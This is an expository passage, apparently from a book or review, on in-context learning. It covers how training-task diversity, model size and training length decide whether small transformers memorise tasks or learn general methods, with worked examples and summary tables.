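A few-shot score partly reflects what the model learns from the examples, and an instruction-tuned model's zero-shot score partly reflects what tuning taught it about following instructions. To remove both effects, a researcher can give an untuned model a task with no examples. If the model succeeds, the ability must come from pretraining alone, as a remembered fact or a general command of language. If it fails without examples but succeeds with them, the researcher can attribute the success to in-context learning. Lu and colleagues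 found that untuned models without examples could not solve complex tasks that need more than memory. They conclude that the abilities listed as emergent are not truly emergent.

That leaves instruction-tuned models, which succeed without examples. In a follow-up study, *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, three of the same researchers (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) tuned Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a selection of FLAN's tasks. They compared each tuned model, given only an instruction, with its untuned original, given worked examples. Across tasks, the two sets of scores were significantly correlated. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, the tuned models solved nothing that the originals couldn't solve with examples.

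They also found that the tuned 13-billion-parameter Llama did best on tasks from its tuning data, less well on related tasks, and worst on unrelated ones. A more controlled version of that experiment showed the same trend, but it was not statistically significant.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference to the untuned OPT model's performance on Story Cloze, so a failure under one prompt is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. The correlation also doesn't show that following an instruction and learning from examples work in the same way. The two models had the same pretraining, so we would expect their results to correlate anyway, because a task that is hard for one will usually be hard for the other.

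Bigoulaeva and colleagues go further and conclude that language models can only extend patterns from their training data, and that fears about their abilities are overstated. Their experiments can't support such a broad claim. They tested models from 2023 with at most 13 billion parameters, which lacked the later training that teaches models to reason at length. They also did not check whether the test tasks had appeared in the pretraining data.

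Even if Lu and colleagues are right that emergent abilities come from in-context learning, that doesn't explain why larger models are better at in-context learning. The 2022 definition of emergence doesn't depend on what produces an ability, and most of the abilities on the 2022 list came from few-shot tests. Attributing them to in-context learning means that one ability has to account for the separate emergence of many others.

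## How many training tasks must a model see before it can learn a new one?

Researchers generate the training tasks themselves so that they can control the exact number. They train a small transformer on these tasks from scratch, then test whether it can learn a task outside that set. The number needed has ranged from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the kind of task, the size of the model, and how success is defined.

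### Thousands of tasks from one set of digits

Kirsch and colleagues built their tasks from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. For each task, they scrambled the images by multiplying every image's list of pixel values by a new matrix of random numbers, then shuffled the ten labels. The scrambled 3s might be labeled 7 in one task and 0 in the next. Images of the same digit still resemble one another after scrambling, so each task has a pattern to learn, but knowing the labels in one task doesn't help with another.

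Each training sequence held 100 labelled images from a single task, and the transformer predicted each label from the images and labels before it. Kirsch and colleagues trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of tasks, then tested each model on tasks with new scramblings.

For comparison, they trained an ordinary network that sees one image at a time and so can't use examples. The number of tasks it could fit rose in proportion to its size, but it failed on new tasks. Transformers could fit more tasks, and those above a certain size, when trained on enough tasks, seemed able to fit any number. Only those transformers could learn unseen tasks, and they needed at least 2^13 (8,192) training tasks.

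As the number of tasks grew, the model went from task memorisation to task recognition and then, with thousands of tasks, to general learning.

The transformer was trained only on tasks made from digits, but the method it learned also worked on other kinds of image. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, on the 100th image after 99 labelled ones. The last column shows the accuracy of a simple classifier trained from scratch on the same 99 examples. Guessing would score 10%.

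| Images | Transformer | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 74 | 70 |
| Clothing | 62 | 51 |
| Japanese characters | 53 | 38 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 19 | 15 |
| House numbers | 15 | 10 |

The transformer did better than the classifier on every row, but 99 examples were too few for either to do well on the last two.

Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Kirsch and colleagues trained 32 copies of a narrower transformer at each number of tasks, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). From about 6,000 tasks, some copies learned the general method while others kept memorising, and almost none fell in between. With enough tasks, every copy learned the general method. When the tasks were made from images of clothing, the change was much smoother.

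A model that was "large enough" in these experiments was still small. The standard transformer had four layers and a width of 256 (the number of values it holds for each position in the sequence), for a total of about 3 million parameters. The smallest GPT-3 model is 40 times larger.

### Memory matters more than parameter count

Parameter count was a poor predictor of how well a network learned. Kirsch and colleagues compared transformers with several recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and store what they learn from it in a fixed-size memory. Networks with equally large memories performed about equally well, although their parameter counts differed widely.

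Memory here means the set of numbers that a network can carry forward from earlier examples to the next prediction. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, carries a few hundred numbers if its width is 256. A transformer of the same width keeps two lists of 256 numbers for every position in every layer. With four layers and 100 positions, that makes

$$2 \times 256 \times 4 \times 100 \approx 205{,}000.$$

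After 99 examples, the LSTM labelled 25% of digits correctly and the transformer labelled 74%. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because Kirsch and colleagues also found large LSTMs hard to train.

This result complicates the claim that in-context learning needs a large model. Adding layers or width to a transformer increases both its memory and its parameter count, so an experiment that only enlarges a transformer can't separate their effects. A longer context adds memory without adding parameters, and Kirsch and colleagues found that accuracy on the last image kept rising as they trained and tested on longer sequences. But longer sequences also contain more examples, which should improve accuracy even without the extra memory.

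### A long plateau before learning begins

A model can also fail to learn new tasks because its training stopped too early. In a run with 2^16 tasks, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Before the drop, performance on unseen tasks got slightly worse because the model was memorising small biases in the training data.

The plateau grew longer as the number of tasks rose. Kirsch and colleagues stopped these runs at 50,000 steps, and by then some models trained on very many tasks had learned nothing. Some of those models might only have needed more training, so the final results alone don't show that too much diversity prevents in-context learning.

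Several changes shortened the plateau. With larger batches (the groups of sequences processed before each weight adjustment), the model escaped the plateau in fewer steps but processed more sequences in total before doing so. Changing a setting in the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight adjustments, cut the plateau by more than half.

The most effective change made the data less varied. A fraction of each batch used one fixed assignment of labels instead of a random one. This removed the plateau completely, and the model still learned the general method, even when most of the data had the fixed labels. A mixture with some easy, repetitive material may therefore work better than one that is as diverse as possible.

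### Two ideal predictors

With scrambled images, nobody knows what the best possible learner would do. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem where one can calculate it. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each example is another list of eight random numbers, x, with a label

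$$y = w \cdot x + \varepsilon$$

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. ε is random noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The transformer sees up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each label in turn.

The researchers drew M tasks from a normal distribution and trained a model only on those, with fresh inputs and noise for every sequence. They then tested the model on new tasks from the same distribution. The ideal predictor for the training tasks is different from the ideal predictor for new tasks.

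The first knows the M training tasks and assumes that every prompt comes from one of them. It estimates w as an average of the known tasks, weighted by how well each one fits the examples so far:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{known}} = p_1 w_1 + \dots + p_M w_M, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-E_1/2\sigma^2} + \dots + e^{-E_M/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here E_i is task i's total squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the labels in the prompt and the labels that task i predicts.

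Raventós and colleagues call it the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, but "known-tasks predictor" is easier to remember. It relies only on task recognition, and no predictor does better on the training tasks.

The second is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that makes no use of the training tasks:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^{\top} y$$

Here each row of X is one example's input, y is the list of labels, and I is the identity matrix. The formula fits a line through the examples but shrinks the estimate towards zero, which has less effect as the number of examples grows. It is the best possible predictor when tasks are drawn from the full normal distribution.

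The training loss covers only the M training tasks, so the known-tasks predictor always has the lowest possible loss. A transformer that minimized this loss perfectly would match that predictor and never learn to solve new tasks.

### The two predictors in one dimension

The difference is easiest to see when w is a single number. Suppose there are two training tasks, w = +1 and w = −1, and the noise variance is again 0.25. The prompt contains one example, with x = 1 and y = 0.5.

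The known-tasks predictor checks how well each task fits. The task +1 predicts a label of 1, which is off by 0.5, so its weight is exp(−0.25/0.5) = 0.607. The task −1 predicts −1, which is off by 1.5, so its weight is exp(−2.25/0.5) = 0.011. The estimate is

$$\hat{w}_{\text{known}} = \frac{0.607 \times 1 + 0.011 \times (-1)}{0.607 + 0.011} \approx 0.96$$

Ridge regression gives

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1^2 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

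Now suppose the true w is 0.5, which is not one of the training tasks, and we add more examples with x = 1. Real labels would scatter around 0.5, but the labels in the table are all exactly 0.5 to make the trend clear.

| Examples | Known-tasks estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.492 |

With more examples, ridge regression approaches the right answer, while the known-tasks predictor assigns a higher and higher probability to the wrong one. This happens because +1 is the closest of its known tasks, and each extra example tends to make −1 less probable.

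On a training task, the known-tasks predictor does better because its list of possible tasks includes the right one. If the true w is +1 and every example is x = 1, y = 1, it estimates w as 0.999 after one example, while ridge regression estimates 0.80 after one and needs four to reach 0.94.

### Where the transformer changes over

Raventós and colleagues trained a transformer with eight layers, a width of 128 and roughly 1.6 million parameters on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 training tasks, the model matched the known-tasks predictor, doing as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved away from that predictor's and towards those of ridge regression, so it got better at new tasks but fell short of the best possible score on the training tasks.

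With 2^15 training tasks, the transformer did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, including those halfway between two training tasks. The known-tasks predictor still did clearly worse than ridge regression with that many tasks, so the transformer can't have succeeded just because every new task was close to a training task.

For a fixed amount of training, this changeover is gradual, so it doesn't by itself define a threshold. Raventós and colleagues defined one by how the model changed when they doubled the number of training sequences but kept the same tasks. Below the threshold, the extra data made the model more like the known-tasks predictor and worse at new tasks, while above it the extra data made the model more like ridge regression. The threshold was between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768), whether they doubled the batch size or the number of steps. At 2^14 tasks, the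 model had seen each task about 7,800 times.

Below the threshold number of training tasks, more data from the same tasks makes the model worse at learning new ones in context, so a larger training set can't substitute for a more varied one in this setting.

The threshold also rises with the dimension of the problem. It was roughly 2^14 tasks in 8 dimensions, 2^15 in 16 and 2^16 in 32, so it only doubled each time the dimension doubled, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small during training, lowered the threshold but made the models less accurate.

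Other researchers have found the same changeover. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it under many training conditions, both for regression and for drawing balls from urns. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that it persists when the training tasks favour some directions over others and doesn't depend on which tasks are in the test.

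The exact number varies much more between experiments. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, repeated the experiment in 8 dimensions with half the noise and a two-layer transformer of 2.65 million parameters. Models trained on up to 128 tasks ended up behaving like the known-tasks predictor, and those trained on 362 or more ended up behaving like ridge regression. Both numbers are far below 16,384, but Carroll and colleagues measured each model's behavior at the end of training, not the effect of more data.

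They also found that the ability can appear and then disappear during training. With between 16 and 128 training tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the model specialized. A model that ends training unable to learn new tasks because it saw too few may therefore have been able to learn them earlier.

The ability to learn new tasks lasts longer when a model trains on more tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that, in a smaller transformer below the threshold, the training step at which the model came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of training tasks. Four times as many tasks therefore nearly doubled the time. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar pattern mathematically for a simplified model of text. In that theory, the model always loses the general solution eventually.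 Raventós and colleagues saw no such decline above the threshold, even when they trained for four times as long.

### Does a larger model need more tasks or fewer?

The digit and regression results seem to conflict on model size. Kirsch and colleagues found that only larger transformers could learn new tasks. But when Raventós and colleagues halved the depth and width of their transformer, to about 200,000 parameters, the threshold number of training tasks fell from between 2^14 and 2^15 to between 2^11 and 2^12. Adding layers or width to this small model raised the threshold again, though widening the original model made no difference.

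The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

- **Difficulty:** Learning to sort scrambled images into ten classes takes a more complicated method than fitting eight numbers. Many of Kirsch and colleagues' transformers may have been too small to carry out any general method. The regression models were already large enough to do something close to ridge regression. When Raventós and colleagues moved to 32 dimensions, they too had to use a larger model.
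- **Measurement:** Kirsch and colleagues measured accuracy on new tasks. The regression threshold marks where more data starts to help with new tasks, which says nothing about how good the model is at them. The small regression model had a lower threshold, but it was also less accurate.

So a model probably needs a minimum size to carry out a general method, and capacity beyond that probably makes it easier to keep memorising.

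*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) shows both effects in a single set of experiments. Each task is defined by two whole numbers, a and b, and the answer z is the remainder when ax + by is divided by 29. For example, if a = 2 and b = 3, then x = 10 and y = 5 give 35, so z is 6. The transformer sees up to 32 examples of x, y and z, but is never given a or b. There are 29 × 29 = 841 possible tasks, so the researchers could train the model on some and keep the rest for testing.

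A six-layer model began to solve unseen tasks when it had trained on about 256 of the 841. Its accuracy on the training tasks fell at the same time, as in the regression experiments. With 256 training tasks, depth made a large difference by the end of training:

- The two-layer model couldn't learn new tasks.
- The four-layer model could.
- The six-layer model had learned to, but then mostly lost the ability and went back to memorising.

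After training on 512 tasks, the two-layer model could also learn new tasks, but by a cruder method. Given the answer for x = 1 and y = 2, it could multiply that answer by 3 to get the answer for x = 3 and y = 6. It failed when the new pair was not a multiple of any pair in the prompt. The four-layer model could also add examples together, so it could get the answer for (3, 3) by adding the answers for (1, 2) and (2, 1). A larger model may therefore learn a better method from the same tasks, as well as need a different number of them.

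Whether a model learns depends on how the training data is arranged as well as on the number of tasks. In experiments by He et al., the models learned only when every batch contained each training task equally often, with the same inputs for every task.

More recent work suggests that the amount of data per task matters more than model size. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences, such as rolls of a biased die, where each task is a hidden set of odds. Three common tasks made up 90% of the data, and a varying number of rare ones shared the rest. As the number of rare tasks rose, the models changed from recognizing tasks to learning them. Making the model 16 times wider only postponed the change. But when Yan and colleagues kept the amount of data per rare task constant,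 the change didn't happen within the range they could test.

Training for longer also delayed the change in their experiments, but it did not move the threshold in Raventós and colleagues' experiments. This difference may come from the uneven mixture of tasks or from the different way of locating the change. No experiment has yet shown which.

The table lists the main thresholds. Because the researchers used different criteria, the numbers are only roughly comparable.

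| Study | Type of task | Model | Training tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsch and colleagues | Scrambled digits | Transformers of various sizes | At least 8,192 |
| Raventós and colleagues | Regression, 8 dimensions | 4 layers, width 64 | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Raventós and colleagues | Regression, 8 dimensions | 8 layers, width 128 | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Carroll and colleagues | Regression, 8 dimensions, less noise | 2 layers, 2.65 million parameters | 128 to 362 |
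| He and colleagues | Remainders after division by 29 | 6 layers, width 512 | About 256 |

### How widely the tasks are spread

In all these experiments, the new tasks came from the same range as the training tasks. Diversity can also mean how much of the space of possible tasks the training data cover, which these experiments did not test. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested it in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* by training transformers on only part of the space.

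They used regression in ten dimensions with 50 examples per prompt. Each task was a vector w of the same length, so the tasks differed only in direction and lay on a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap of that sphere, which contained all directions within a chosen angle of a fixed one. An angle of 15° gives a small patch, 90° half the sphere, and 180° all of it. At first, they drew a new task for each training sequence, so the number of tasks was practically unlimited and only their spread was restricted.

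When the cap was narrower than about 120°, the model did well on new tasks inside it and worse on tasks outside it. When the cap was about 120° or wider, the model did well everywhere, even on tasks pointing almost directly away from the cap's centre. With noisy labels, the threshold was about 135°.

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of a sphere, because most of the surface lies near the equator. The result is still surprising for two reasons. First, the tasks on the far side were at least 55° away from anything in training, and a predictor that assumed all tasks came from the cap would have failed on them. Second, the change also came near 120° in three dimensions, where the same cap covers only 75% of the sphere. Even models trained on a 45° cap, less than 1% of the sphere in ten dimensions, did better on the far side than a predictor that assumed all tasks came from that cap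 could.

Narrow training also had an advantage. On tasks from their own cap, the specialized models beat ordinary least squares, the standard method that does not shrink its estimates towards zero, when the prompt contained only a few examples.

Goddard and colleagues then varied both kinds of diversity together, training 480 models with 12 angles and between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Models trained on too few tasks learned only those tasks. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap could also learn new tasks from that cap, but only models trained on many tasks from a wide cap could learn new tasks from the whole sphere. The boundary of this last group ran diagonally across the grid of angles and task counts, so the number of tasks needed to generalize to the whole sphere depended on how widely the training tasks were spread.

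Depth had no effect on the critical angle, which stayed near 120° for models with two, three and ten layers, all trained on 2,048 tasks. A larger model can need more tasks before it stops memorising them, but Goddard and colleagues found no sign that it needs a wider range of tasks or can manage with a narrower one.

The angle depends on the kind of task. It was about 135° for a simple classification problem, and about 60° or 135° for tasks that were small neural networks, depending on how the researchers sampled the networks' parameters. Some gaps in training may also be harder to generalize across than others. Goddard and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on test tasks that were at right angles to all the training tasks.

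*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) measures diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces (the equivalents of lines and planes in a larger space) that the training tasks occupy. It proves for a simplified model that, with enough of this diversity, the model can succeed on tasks from regions absent from the training data, and it confirms this in transformers. It also finds that such diversity can speed up training, because the model first learns what the tasks have in common and then quickly learns their differences. In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, adding more scrambled tasks lengthened the plateau.

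## Why does task diversity turn memorising into learning?

With enough training tasks, a small transformer learns a general method, even though the known-tasks predictor would give a lower training loss. The network may not have the capacity to store all the tasks, or memorising them may take so long that it learns the general method first.

In this research, "memorising" covers both task memorisation and task recognition.

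### Limited room or limited time

According to the capacity account, a network can memorise only a limited number of tasks, while a general method uses the same amount of capacity however many tasks there are. Beyond some number of tasks, the general method therefore gives a lower loss than the best memorised solution that fits in the network. If so, larger networks should need more tasks before they generalise, and further training should not return them to memorising.

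On the race account, the network has enough room to store all the tasks, but storing more of them takes longer, while the time it needs to find the general method hardly depends on their number. Once either approach works, little error remains for training to correct, so the other develops slowly or not at all. If this is right, researchers should be able to move the threshold by changing the speed of either process in a network of fixed size. The network may also memorise the tasks after finding the general method if they train it for long enough.

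### A race inside a one-layer transformer

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, compared the two accounts on a very simple problem. They generated K items, each a list of 63 random numbers with a fixed, randomly chosen label of +1 or −1. Each prompt shows 100 labelled items, then repeats one of them without its label. The network can answer by remembering the label, or by finding the matching item in the prompt and copying its label. They tested copying with new items, which the network can't have memorised, and memory with familiar items that had no match in the prompt. K measures diversity here, although each "task" is only one item and its label.

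The network had one attention layer followed by a feedforward network, which processes each position separately. It memorised the labels and could not copy when there were far fewer than 10,000 items, but copied instead of memorising when there were far more.

To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy simplified the network into two separate parts whose outputs add up. The feedforward part sees only the final item and memorises labels. The attention part copies, and two numbers describe it. The first, β, controls how sharply attention focuses on the matching item. The match receives a share of the attention equal to

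$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + N - 1}$$

where N is the number of labelled items in the prompt. With N = 100, the share is 1% when β is 0 and 50% when β is 4.6. The second number, w, is the weight of the copied label in the final answer. Both start near zero, and early in training they change at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - a w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta}$$

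Here c is the average probability that the memorising part gives to the wrong label, and a is a number between 0 and 1. w and β each grow faster as the other gets larger, so copying appears suddenly after a long period of little progress. But both growth rates are proportional to c, which starts at about one half and falls as the feedforward part memorises. If c gets close to zero too soon, copying never develops.

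The outcome therefore depends on how long memorising takes. Nguyen and Reddy trained the feedforward part alone on 500 to 50,000 items and found that the time grew roughly as K^0.7. This is their memorisation scaling law, and it means that twice as many items take about 1.6 times as long. The time needed to learn copying is proportional to N and doesn't depend on K. At the threshold K*, the two times are equal:

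$$(K^*)^{0.7} \propto N, \qquad \text{so} \qquad K^* \propto N^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}$$

Doubling the length of the prompt should therefore multiply the threshold by about 2.7.

### Tests that favour the race

Nguyen and Reddy tested this prediction in the original one-layer transformer and measured an exponent of 1.41. The capacity account doesn't explain this result, since a longer prompt doesn't add anything to store. The feedforward part also had spare capacity. It was learning 50,000 items, five times the threshold, fast enough that it would have memorised them all with enough training.

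A stranger prediction is that balancing the labels in each prompt makes copying harder to learn. In an ordinary prompt, the correct label tends to be slightly more common than the other one, because the item in question is among the labelled ones. This small clue pushes w in the right direction at the start of training. When Nguyen and Reddy removed it by putting exactly 50 labels of each kind in every prompt, many more runs failed to learn copying, even though the number of items to store had not changed.

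The theory also explains why runs near the threshold differ so much. The time needed to learn copying depends exponentially on the starting value of β, so a small random difference in that value can determine whether the network learns to copy. In about 250 runs near the threshold, the network usually learned to copy early or not at all, as Kirsch and colleagues had seen with scrambled digits.

These results are strong evidence against the capacity account for this network. They don't rule it out for other networks, because the same theory allows for a network that can never memorise all its items, and such a network would always learn to copy eventually.

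### One threshold for speed and another for capacity

Both accounts can apply to the same network. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from K ten-state Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

The general method uses an induction head to count which states followed the current one earlier in the sequence. The memorising method combines information about neighbouring pairs of states into a vector that identifies the chain, and later layers turn this vector into the chain's odds for the next state. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the vector with one from another sequence, the network's predictions fitted the other sequence's chain.

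They found two thresholds:

| Number of chains | Earlier in training | With much more training |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorises | Memorises |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Uses the general method | Memorises |
| More than about 7,000 | Uses the general method | Uses the general method |

How fast the network learns the general method, relative to how fast it memorises, determines the lower threshold. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of one component of the general method, without changing the network's design, the threshold roughly doubled. In another experiment, they sped up memorising by giving part of the network the identity of the chain each sequence came from, and the threshold rose tenfold.

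The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns the vector into predictions cut the threshold tenfold. The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the lower threshold, because nobody can train a network forever to see whether it eventually memorises. Gibson and colleagues measured how long the network took, after learning the general method, to beat it on the training chains. With K training chains, this time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)². By that formula, the general method lasts four times as long with 5,250 chains as with 3,500. Estimating the threshold from the fraction of chains the network had memorised gave about 5,000 instead.

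Two thresholds may explain part of why the regression experiments disagree. The threshold Raventós and colleagues measured resembles the upper one, and it fell when they shrank the network, as the capacity account predicts. The much lower figure from Carroll and colleagues may be closer to the result of a race.

### How many tasks determine the general rule?

In some simplified models, researchers can calculate the result of training instead of measuring it. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, did this for the regression problem, in which each task is a hidden list of d numbers. Linear attention leaves out the step that lets ordinary attention concentrate on a few positions. Apart from a small extra term, their model predicts the label of a new input as

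$$\hat{y} = x_{\text{new}} \cdot \Gamma\left(\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} y_i x_i\right)$$

where ℓ is the number of examples. The average in brackets is a rough estimate of the hidden list, and Γ is a table of learned weights that corrects it.

The main result concerns the gap between the model's error on new tasks and its error on the k training tasks. With very long prompts, plenty of training data and no noise in the labels, the gap is

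$$1 - \frac{k}{d} \ \text{ if } k < d, \qquad 0 \ \text{ if } k > d$$

On this scale, a model that always answers zero has an error of 1. In 100 dimensions, 25 tasks leave a gap of 0.75, 75 tasks leave 0.25, and the gap closes at 100. With fewer tasks than dimensions, the training tasks miss some directions entirely, so training can't determine how Γ should act on those directions.

By this formula, eight tasks would be enough in eight dimensions, but Raventós and colleagues needed more than 16,000. The gap arises mainly because linear attention can't carry out the known-tasks predictor, so the theory gives the number of tasks needed to determine the general rule but leaves out the competition with memorising.

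Lu, Letey and colleagues also trained ordinary two-block transformers in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The gap nearly closed when there were slightly fewer tasks than dimensions. However, these models were trained on little data, about 4,000 sequences in 20 dimensions, compared with 128 million in the experiment by Raventós and colleagues.

In the linear theory, as the number of training sequences grows, the error on new tasks rises to a peak at about d² sequences, roughly the number of learned weights, and then falls. Small transformers showed a similar peak. Lu, Letey and colleagues doubt that it occurs in language models, which are rarely trained on the same text twice.

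Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, calculated how a similar model changes during training. They describe its weights as a set of independent directions, each of which approaches its final value exponentially:

$$z_i(t) = \frac{b_i}{\Lambda_i}\left(1 - e^{-\Lambda_i t}\right)$$

Here t is training time, and b_i depends on the labels. Λ_i is large if the training prompts vary a lot along direction i, so the model learns these directions first.

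In ten dimensions, the model has 110 weights to learn. With ten training prompts, its training error fell almost to zero while its error on new tasks rose. With 100 prompts, both errors fell. But each prompt came from a different task, so this experiment can't separate the effect of more tasks from that of more data.

### The general rule as a stage on the way to memorising

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, the theory in which the network always ends up memorising, explains why the network learns the general rule first. The explanation does not involve the network's capacity or how fast its circuits form. The data are artificial documents, each with words drawn at random from one of D topics. A topic gives each of the V words in the vocabulary a fixed probability.

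For a new topic, the best estimate of the probability that a word comes next is the number of times it has occurred plus one, divided by the number of words so far plus the vocabulary size. If the vocabulary has four words and five of the first eight words are "rain", the estimate for "rain" is (5 + 1)/(8 + 4), or 50%.

A specialised predictor instead works out which training topic the document comes from and uses that topic's odds. This is better for familiar topics, but the network must first learn about D × V odds from its training text. Even for an ideal learner, the loss exceeds that of the perfect specialised predictor by about

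$$\frac{D(V-1)}{2 \times \text{training tokens}}$$

Specialising therefore takes many more than D × V training tokens. The counting rule becomes worthwhile after about V²/(2G) tokens, where G is its average advantage over treating all words as equally likely. Because this token count doesn't depend on D, adding topics delays specialisation but not the counting rule, so the network can handle new topics for a longer part of training.

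One-block transformers followed both predictions closely, without any constants adjusted to fit. The specialised networks also did better on new documents from the training topics, so they had not merely memorised documents. A developer who tested only on such documents would see steady improvement while the network lost its ability to handle new topics.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about regression. They study kernel regression, a method that predicts by comparing a new input with its training data in a fixed way. It can't form circuits like those in a transformer, yet it still solves new tasks after a moderate amount of training. As the data increase, it goes through three stages:

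1. It learns the average of the training tasks.
2. It learns a simple correction, based on the examples in the prompt, that comes close to ridge regression. At this point it does best on new tasks.
3. It learns finer details of the training tasks, which pull its estimates towards the nearest one.

On this view, a model that follows the general rule has only partly memorised its training tasks. Turnbull and Simon argue that the number of tasks matters less than how closely they resemble the normal distribution from which new tasks are drawn. With more tasks, a random sample resembles that distribution in finer detail, so the model has less to learn in the last stage. When they removed these finer details from a transformer's training tasks but kept the number of tasks the same, the transformer took substantially longer to memorise them.

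This shows that a general rule can appear without a race between circuits, but transformers may work differently. Experiments by Gibson and colleagues are good evidence that at least one transformer has separate circuits whose relative speeds matter.

### How the ability fades

A network can lose in-context learning while its training loss is still falling. Singh, Chan and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten characters in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). Each prompt had eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one, and three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled image. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could answer by copying the label from the prompt or recalling it from memory. To test copying, they randomly relabelled the characters as 0 or 1.

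Accuracy on this test rose well above the 50% expected from guessing, then gradually fell. An earlier study with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 training steps, before the peak. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

Making the network deeper didn't reliably help, and an 18-layer model peaked lower than a 12-layer one. Wider networks peaked higher and declined more slowly. Networks trained on more characters did too, even with the total number of images held at 256,000. Training on 12,800 characters with 20 images each worked better than training on 1,600 characters with 160 each.

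The network can end up combining memory with information from the prompt, rather than switching to memory alone. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that a two-layer network eventually remembered which label went with the character, then looked for that label in the prompt. It was right 98.7% of the time even when the label stood beside the wrong character, but did little better than chance when the label was missing.

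The hybrid method and copying used almost the same second layer, and only the first layer changed between them. In this network, copying could develop quickly only because the slower hybrid method was building the part they shared. This conflicts with Nguyen and Reddy's assumption that the two parts are largely independent. Copying also lasted when the prompt contained the same image as the question, rather than another drawing of the same character.

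A penalty on large weights can preserve in-context learning or destroy it, depending on which parts of the network it applies to. In the 2023 experiments, a moderate penalty on the whole network seemed to prevent in-context learning from declining for as long as the runs lasted. A penalty on the feedforward layers alone reduced the decline, but one on the attention layers alone did not. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, which fits this pattern, the network goes on memorising very slowly after it has learned to copy. As it relies more on memory, copying contributes less, and a penalty on the attention weights pulls w back towards zero.

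In their theory, copying fades only with a penalty, but Singh, Chan and colleagues saw it fade without one. They suggest that attention never picks out the match perfectly, so stored labels eventually give a slightly lower loss.

### More training is not the same as more tasks

Treating "scale" as a single quantity is therefore misleading. In the topic model with 512 topics and 32 words, specialisation begins at around 512 × 32, or roughly 16,000 training tokens. A network trained on 5,000 tokens is below that threshold. With ten times as many tokens from the same topics, it is well past the threshold and loses the ability to handle new topics. If the number of topics also increases tenfold, to 5,120, the threshold rises by the same factor, so the network stays below it and keeps that ability.

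Language models have not shown an obvious decline of this kind. The in-context learning scores that Olsson and colleagues measured did not fall later in training, but those scores are weak evidence about whether a model can learn new tasks. Singh, Chan and colleagues suggest that the great variety of ordinary text may delay the decline. If so, small models trained on very large amounts of text would be the natural place to look for it.

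The main predictions have so far been tested on much smaller networks:

| Prediction | Networks used in the tests |
|---|---|
| The threshold grows as the 1.43 power of prompt length | One-layer transformer |
| Speed sets one threshold and capacity another | Two-layer transformer, width 64 |
| The gap closes when there are about as many tasks as dimensions | Linear attention and a two-block transformer |
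| Specialisation begins at about D × V training tokens | One-block transformers |
| In-context learning fades with further training | Transformers of various sizes, including 12 and 18 layers |

Singh, Chan and colleagues came closest to language by replacing the images with word representations from Meta's LLaMA models. In-context learning faded there too, and sooner than with images. But they were still training a small transformer to match items with labels, not to predict ordinary text.

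## What in ordinary text gives rise to in-context learning?

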